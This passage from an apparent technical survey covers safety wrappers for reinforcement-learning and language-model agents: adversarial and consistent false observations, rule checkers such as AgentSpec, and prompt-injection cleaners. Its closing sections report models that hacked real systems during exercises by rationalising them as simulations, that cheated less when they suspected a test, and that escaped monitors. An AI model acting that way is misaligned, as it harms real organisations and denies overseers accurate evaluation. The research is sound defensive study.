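A lower reward does not necessarily mean more danger. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured safety directly in simulations of a car, a drone and a four-legged "ant". In the *Run* task, the robot earns reward for moving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost for crossing one or exceeding a speed limit. In the *Circle* task, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the permitted area. The researchers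 trained the policies with a version of PPO that limits the average cost per episode to 5, then altered each number in the observation by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for the drone and ant.

The table shows the average cost per episode over five training runs with 50 test episodes each. "Worst" is the highest result among four ways of choosing harmful changes.

| Task | Accurate observations | Random noise | Worst change | Worst change, after training on altered observations |
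|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.0 |
| Drone, Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 |
| Ant, Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 |
| Drone, Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 42.0 | 12.3 |
| Ant, Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 |

All six policies met the limit when observations were accurate, but random noise alone pushed four of them over it. Liu and colleagues attribute this fragility to the tasks being *tempting*, their term for tasks in which some unsafe policies earn more reward than the best safe one. They prove that, under certain conditions, the best safe policy in such a task reaches the limit exactly, so it has no margin for error.

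In five of the six tasks, false observations chosen to raise the reward were about as harmful as those chosen to raise the cost, or more so. In the Run task, the car's reward rose from 561 to 625 as its cost rose from 0.2 to 184, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have concluded that the car was doing better.

By contrast, changing the car's actions as much as possible left its cost in the Run task at 0.04, lower than with accurate observations. Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss of reward may keep an agent away from risky situations. This matters for wrappers such as BYOVLA, which evaluate an image edit by how much it changes the robot's planned movement, because a large change can be harmless and a smaller one can take a robot over a limit it was already close to.

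These agents had no shield or filter. The results show that false observations can make a policy violate constraints it satisfied in training, but they do not show how much a shield or filter would have helped.

### False observations that stay consistent over time

A detector can catch many false observations because they are inconsistent with one another, as when a pole's angle jumps between two frames. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) studies false observations without such inconsistencies.

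Their simplest example has two starting states with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. For the robot, this could mean that the obstacle is on the left in a third of runs and on the right in the rest. If the observation always shows the wrong side, the robot turns into the obstacle every time, but it observes "left" in two-thirds of runs instead of one-third, which a detector would eventually flag. If the observation is instead false whenever the obstacle is on the left and in half of the runs when it is on the right, the robot observes "left" in exactly a third of runs, as it should, so no statistical test on these observations can reveal the problem. The robot still turns the wrong way in two-thirds of runs, for an average of about −6.3.

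For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues compare whole sequences of observations and actions. They call a false sequence ε-*illusory* if

KL( sequences with accurate observations ‖ sequences with false ones ) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, the agent's experience is statistically the same as normal, even though the true state is different. The researchers trained such illusions in four simulated tasks and tested them against a detector that raised false alarms in about 3 percent of normal episodes. They compared the illusions with false observations that had the same maximum size but did not have to be consistent.

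| Task | Normal reward | Reward, inconsistent | Detected | Reward, consistent | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 3.6% |
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 3.7% |
| Cheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −761 | 95.6% | −261 | 1.6% |

Consistent false observations were somewhat less harmful than inconsistent ones but almost impossible to detect, and people did no better than the detector. Ten students watched short clips of the pendulum and the pole and marked those that seemed to show a different system from the one in an introductory video. They marked 34 percent of the normal clips, 32 percent of the consistent false ones and more than 80 percent of the inconsistent ones. A study this small could have missed a modest difference between the normal and consistent clips, but not one as large as the difference between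 the normal and inconsistent clips.

An observation can be false even if the image, or a series of images, looks realistic. This applies to wrappers that replace suspect images with a world model's predictions. If the first prediction is wrong, the later ones can be perfectly consistent with it and still show a scene that does not exist.

### Phantom hazards and displaced cars

Several driving experiments from 2026 show the same problem in vehicles. In *MirrorGuard* (2026), data from a simulated car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, contained a reflection that looked like another car. The tracking software estimated a probability close to 1 that this phantom car existed, and the simulated car stopped. One test ended in a rear-end collision. When the reflection was turned off in the same scene, no phantom appeared and the car didn't stop.

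A false observation can also show a real object in the wrong place. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), the apparent position of a real vehicle shifted by 0.31 m, then 0.63 m, then 0.91 m. The driving software inferred that the vehicle was moving into its path and braked hard.

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, studied cars that share sensor data to compensate for blocked views. They shifted the apparent positions of real vehicles by at most half a metre per frame. In closed-loop simulation, making a vehicle appear closer to a car's lane caused needless braking in 75 percent of scenarios. Making it appear farther from the lane, which partly hides a real hazard, raised the risk of collision in 40 percent. Existing detectors caught fewer than 13 percent of these changes because they look for large disagreements, such as a vehicle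 that appears in one car's data but not in another's.

### Robots with black, frozen or altered images

VLA policies can also fail by doing nothing. In *FreezeVLA* (2025), altered images made three of these policies stop acting and no longer respond to instructions in an average of 76.2 percent of tests. A robot arm in this state might not move away from a person when ordered to.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary camera faults on a robot arm with one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. They blacked out or froze one camera's image and measured physical effects as well as task success. The table shows results for the policy π₀.₅ in the LIBERO simulator, with the wrist camera faulty from the start.

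| | Normal | Black | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Moved another object more than 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
| Steps spent touching another object | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Sustained force above 100 newtons | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |

The frozen image was more realistic than the black one but far more dangerous. With a black image, the robot's commands were smaller on average, which may have limited the damage. With a frozen image, the robot kept acting on an outdated scene. Its commands closely matched those it would have given with a working camera for about the first second, but were almost unrelated to them after 2.5 to 4 seconds. A wrapper that checks the robot's actions only at the moment of an edit would not detect this divergence. A wrapper can also freeze part of the image by design, as Song and colleagues' wrapper does with its painted background.

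Black images, however, led to more dropped objects than frozen ones. When the wrist camera failed after the robot had gripped an object, π₀.₅ dropped it in 4.0 percent of episodes with a black image and 2.0 percent with a frozen one. When π₀.₅ also had no information about the robot's position and fingers, the drop rate with a black image was 28.7 percent.

The policy controlled a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with working cameras, nine with a black scene image and five with a frozen one. It never succeeded with a faulty wrist camera. In two of the nine successes with a black image, the arm touched something it should not have. In simulation, the arm had moved closer to its joint limits when an image froze, but the real arm did not do so consistently.

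Suh and colleagues also ran a simulator test similar to masking, in which they hid objects from one camera but left them physically in place. Hiding them from the wrist camera reduced success from about 95 percent to less than 3 percent and increased contact with surrounding objects, even though the other camera still showed everything. Because this also hid the object the robot had to pick up, the test does not show what happens when a mask hides only an obstacle.

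### Do the results apply to well-meant edits?

Many of the figures above overstate the danger of a safety wrapper, because they come from attackers who search for the most harmful change, which a wrapper does not do. The walking robots lost about four-fifths of their reward to the worst changes but almost nothing to random ones. The success rate in *FreezeVLA* likewise does not indicate how often an ordinary edit would stop a robot.

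A wrapper's errors differ from random noise. A mask alters the part of the image that contains a hazard, where an error matters most. If it misidentifies an object, it may repeat the mistake in every frame, so the errors do not average out. Its edits can also be much larger than the changes of 0.025 or 0.05 that Liu and colleagues allowed.

The best evidence about well-intentioned alterations comes from Suh and colleagues, who tried replacing the policy's internal encoding of a faulty image with the average encoding of normal training images. When the scene camera was black, this repair raised π₀.₅'s success rate from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of episodes in which the arm disturbed another object also rose, from 6.7 to 13.3 percent (10 to 20 of 150 episodes). That increase alone could be due to chance, but disturbance also rose with the other camera and in policies trained without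 information about the robot's own position. Suh and colleagues suggest that the policy treated the replacement as a valid observation and moved more freely, although it had no new information about the scene. For frozen images, the same repair reduced contact, disturbance and excessive joint speed because it removed outdated information.

The way the harm arises therefore carries over to wrappers more than its size does. A policy will act on a realistic replacement observation as if it were true. A sequence of observations can be consistent and still be false. An edit that helps the robot finish its task can also lead it to hit more things on the way.

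### Which defences help

Training on altered observations is the most general defence, but in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, the defended policies in the table earned 11 to 49 percent less reward than ordinary ones when observations were accurate. A designer who expects only sensor noise can train with random noise instead. This kept the average cost under such noise below the limit in five of the six tasks and reduced reward by less than 5 percent in all but one. It did not protect the car from the worst changes to its observations in the Run task, where the cost was still about 184.

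Defences of this kind weaken as the changes to observations grow. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested *randomised smoothing*, which adds noise to the observation so that the policy depends less on its exact values. Smoothing improved performance under tampering by an average of 61 percent when the changes were small and 15 percent when they were four times as large. A policy that learns to ignore small differences may also ignore one that matters, such as a glass in a robot's path.

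Training with missing images had mixed effects. Suh and colleagues blacked out one camera in 20 percent of training examples. When the scene camera froze, this training raised success from 2.7 to 53.0 percent and reduced the share of episodes with disturbed objects from 25.3 to 6.0 percent. But when the wrist camera froze, similar training for that camera increased contact with other objects from 5.9 to 10.0 percent of steps in a policy that received no information about the robot's own position.

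Checking the relevant objects one by one helps protect against phantom or displaced ones. The *MirrorGuard* filter removed more than 98 percent of the phantom lidar points, and at one of the two angles tested, the remaining points never formed an object that the car tracked. Zhang, Zhang and Mao built a detector that examines the objects affecting the car's plans. It performed much better than earlier detectors but still caught only 58 to 84 percent of the displacements at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

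Old observations need a different test because each image was accurate when the camera took it. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that outdated measurements can make a normally acceptable controller overshoot and violate constraints, and recommends correcting actions online as a last resort. A time stamp or a comparison with the joint sensors can reveal the delay, and ActFovea uses such evidence to stop the robot when an image stays frozen. But the response has to fit the fault. When Yu and colleagues tested images that were constantly three frames late, a simple rule that paused the robot whenever its images were old reduced success from 76.2 percent to zero.

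None of these checks can identify a perfectly consistent false sequence from the observations alone, which is why Franzmeyer and colleagues call for protection in the hardware as well as the software. Designing an observation mask is easier because the wrapper keeps the original observation and a record of what it changed. The wrapper can pass the original to a shield or filter, and it can also tell the agent that something is missing by adding a signal to its observation. In the left-or-right example, that signal lets the robot learn to stop.

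## Wrappers around language-model agents

A language model can also be the agent in the loop. Developers first train it to predict text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement learning, to carry out tasks. Its actions are *tool calls*, such as calls to run a program, send an email or transfer money, which software around the model carries out. Its observations are the tool outputs, files and web pages that come back. The true state is what the bank account or disk contains, most of which the model never reads.

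Both kinds of environment-side wrapper can also be applied to language-model agents. A wrapper can check each tool call before it takes effect, as a post-shield does, or edit tool outputs before the model reads them, as an observation mask does.

### Rules that check tool calls

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, introduced a small programming language for such checks. Suppose a user asks an assistant to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a new employee might have the same name. The body of a rule for this case is

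```
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
```

The trigger is the event that makes the program consult the rule. The check is a condition that is either true or false, and the exclamation mark means "not". The rule blocks any transfer to someone outside the family until the user approves it. A rule with several conditions takes effect only when all of them are true. Each condition is a short function that can use the user's request and the record of the agent's steps so far.

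AgentSpec runs inside LangChain, a widely used library for building agents. One function in LangChain repeats the cycle of planning, acting and observing, much as every action in Gymnasium goes through the step method. AgentSpec interrupts this cycle before a tool call, after the tool returns its result, and when the agent ends its task. If the agent has violated a rule, the program can respond in four ways:

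- It can end the task.
- It can ask the user whether to proceed.
- It can execute an action that the rule's author chose in advance, such as increasing a car's following distance.
- It can inform the model of the violation and let it plan a different action.

The last response avoids action aliasing, because the model receives a message about the rule instead of an unexplained result. But the replacement action comes from the same model that proposed the action that broke the rule, so it is less predictable than a fixed fallback.

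### Test results and false alarms

Wang and colleagues gave a programming agent 750 risky instructions, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The 58 programs in two categories did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Of the other 364, the rules flagged 91 percent and missed 31. Of those 31, 22 were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities, which leak secrets indirectly, for instance through how long a calculation takes.

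The researchers then reviewed the 333 flagged programs as a user would and judged 58 of them, or 17 percent, harmless. These false alarms came from four categories in which every flagged program was harmless. One rule stopped 24 scripts for unpacking stored data, which can be dangerous if the data comes from an untrusted source, but these scripts unpacked data they contained themselves. Every instruction in the test was meant to be risky, so the 17 percent is a poor guide to how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

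A second test used a robot agent. Without rules, the agent carried out as many as 79 percent of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent, a relative drop of about 7 percent. In a third test, driving software complied with traffic law in every run of all eight scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, although a rule that asks the user also has to wait for a reply.

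People wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results apply to dangers that someone has anticipated. Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write rules from a few examples. Its rules stopped 87 percent of the risky programs and prevented five of the eight traffic violations. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 96 percent and a recall of 71 percent, which would mean that 4 percent of alarms were false and that the rules missed 29 percent of the hazards. (It also gives 96 percent as the share of hazards stopped, which is inconsistent with that recall.)

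Some of the model's rules were too broad and others too narrow. One banned pouring altogether, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant. Another protected only the configuration files that appeared in the examples, not similar ones.

### Checks by a second model, and checks during execution

Some conditions, such as whether a message discloses private information, are too vague for a short function to check. *ShieldAgent* (2025) uses a language model with tools to evaluate them. It groups its rules into *action rule circuits*, which connect an action to the true-or-false statements that decide whether it is permitted. To check an action, ShieldAgent retrieves similar checks from its memory, writes a step-by-step plan, and uses tools to determine whether each statement is true. It stores successful checks as examples for later ones. This saves work, but if it stores a mistaken check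 as a success, it could repeat the mistake. The paper's benchmark has 3,110 cases, with labels for the violations and the policies they break.

Even a permitted action can become unsafe while the agent is carrying it out. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) therefore added a monitor that follows the action after approval and can interrupt it, undo it or hand control to a person. In 1,000 randomised trials in simulation, their wrapper intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions, and other wrappers that filter actions beforehand did equally well. When conditions changed during execution, an agent without the wrapper always continued unsafely, but the monitor reduced this to 22.2 percent. The monitor detected 61.3 percent of violations during execution, while the other wrappers detected none.

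### Why rules lack a shield's guarantee

The language model that wrote rules for the driving software produced one that stops the car suddenly whenever an obstacle is within 5 m. The car in the earlier examples needs 10 m to stop, so under this rule it would brake too late. A shield computed from a model of the car is built by working backwards from the crash. A rule contains no such calculation, so its author has to work out what an action can lead to and write the answer into the condition.

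Tool calls have the same problem. A rule that forbids transfers above $1,000 permits ten transfers of $900. AgentSpec gives each condition the record of earlier steps, so the person writing the rule could add a condition on the running total, but they would have to anticipate the problem. If the specification limited total spending and the model included the balance, solving the safety game would identify the dangerous sequences automatically.

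A rule offers a narrower guarantee. If the program intercepts every transfer and evaluates the condition correctly, no transfer to a stranger goes through without the user's approval. For a single irreversible action, that may be all the user needs. Qin and colleagues prove a similar guarantee, that every action has to pass through their wrapper. This rules out unchecked actions, but a badly written rule can still allow actions it should block.

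Building the model that a shield needs would be far harder for a language-model agent than for a drone on a grid, because the designer would have to list every possible result of sending an email or running a program. For an email, that includes what its recipients might do.

### Cleaning tool outputs

A web page can contain instructions aimed at the agent. For example, a user might ask for the price of a hotel room, and the hotel's page might include an instruction for AI assistants to forward the user's emails. The model receives both the page and the user's request as text, and may treat both as instructions. A *cleaner* is an observation mask that removes the planted instruction before the model reads the page. In AgentSpec's cycle, it would run just after a tool returns its result.

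Spieker's principle of making the smallest sufficient change also applies here, but harmless text is often full of instructions. An agent asked to install a program needs the commands in the manual, and an email that reads "please book the room for Friday" may be what the user wants the agent to act on. Removing every command would make both tasks impossible, so a cleaner has to compare each passage with the user's request. Searching for odd wording is not enough either, since Wang and colleagues cite research in which filters for statistically unusual text were ineffective against planted content that looked harmless.

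A stricter cleaner passes on only the information the task requires, such as the price and the date. This leaves the planted line few ways to reach the agent, but the agent also loses anything the designer did not expect to matter, such as a note that the price excludes tax.

Tests of a cleaner should measure at least how many planted instructions it removes, how much legitimate text it removes with them, and how often the agent still completes its task. Because planted instructions are rare, even a cleaner with a low error rate can damage more harmless documents than it cleans infected ones. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and the cleaner removes 95 percent of these instructions but also damages 1 percent of harmless documents. Out of 100,000 documents, it cleans 95, misses 5 and damages 999 harmless ones. An agent that reads 50 harmless documents for a task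 has about a 40 percent chance of receiving at least one damaged one. The task may still succeed if the missing text is an advertisement on a web page, but it may fail if the missing text is a line in a configuration file.

An instruction that the cleaner misses causes harm only if the model follows it and the resulting tool call goes through. A rule that requires approval before the agent forwards emails would therefore also protect the user from the five missed documents. Like other observation masks, the cleaner should signal what is missing, for which it can leave a visible note where it removed text. The model can then ask the user about the gap.

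### Agents misinformed about their setting

A task prompt is also an observation, and it can be false. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models entered outside computer systems without authorisation during security exercises. The prompts described a fictional target and an environment without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Of the three kinds of false observation described earlier, this was the kind that hides a real hazard. Anthropic has examined three of the incidents in depth.

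| Model | How it interpreted its setting | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Repeatedly stated that everything was simulated | Published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise | Downloaded user data and deleted records |
| Internal research model | Tested the connection and concluded that it had reached a replica of the internet | Entered outside accounts, then stopped when it recognised its mistake |

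In July, Anthropic had called these incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Its later experiments undermined that explanation. The researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that received the same tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, were much more likely to interpret them as coming from a real system. Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

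Anthropic now attributes the incidents to recklessness in pursuing the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The false prompt supported that reasoning, but correcting the prompt might not have been enough. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), internet access was deliberate, yet Mythos 5 still took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated that test in simulation. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

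The exercises in the September report ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models, so the researchers later applied several of these wrappers to the records. The classifiers that block cyberattacks in its public model Claude Fable 5 would have stopped all three main incidents. The classifiers that check autonomous actions in its programming tool would have stopped two. A monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated.

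That monitor had no better information than the agent, like a safety filter that receives an edited camera image. A wrapper that checks where a connection actually leads does not have to rely on the agent's account, but the designer's own records can also be wrong. Qin and colleagues' wrapper applies different rules in simulation and on a real robot, so it would apply the wrong rules to a real robot labelled as a simulation. Removing the connection would have been the most reliable protection in these incidents, and Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended.

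### Models that suspect a test

A model can also doubt a setting that the prompt describes correctly. In December 2026, AISI published test results in the post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a report on AISI's findings by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test. It was not necessarily sure in those runs, and did not necessarily change its behaviour. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the post, that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

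Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that awareness of being tested affects their behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers found internal activity linking this awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the awareness made the choices better or worse, or by how much.

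*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which models had an opportunity to cheat on a task. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 percent of runs. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the comparison used a single environment. The opposite happened in the Mythos 5 incident, where the model used the idea of a simulation to justify continuing. Testers therefore cannot assume that suspicion always makes a model look safer than it is.

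If an agent behaves better when it suspects a test, testing it together with its wrapper can underestimate the harm in use. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden tool call in 7 percent of runs when it suspects a test and in 34 percent when it does not, and the wrapper misses 4 percent of such calls. The test would find harm in about 0.3 percent of runs, but the rate in use would be almost 1.4 percent. Testers can avoid part of this error by running the wrapper on a fixed set of recorded tool calls, some forbidden and some harmless. The agent's suspicions cannot affect that result, although the recorded calls may differ from those the agent would make in use.
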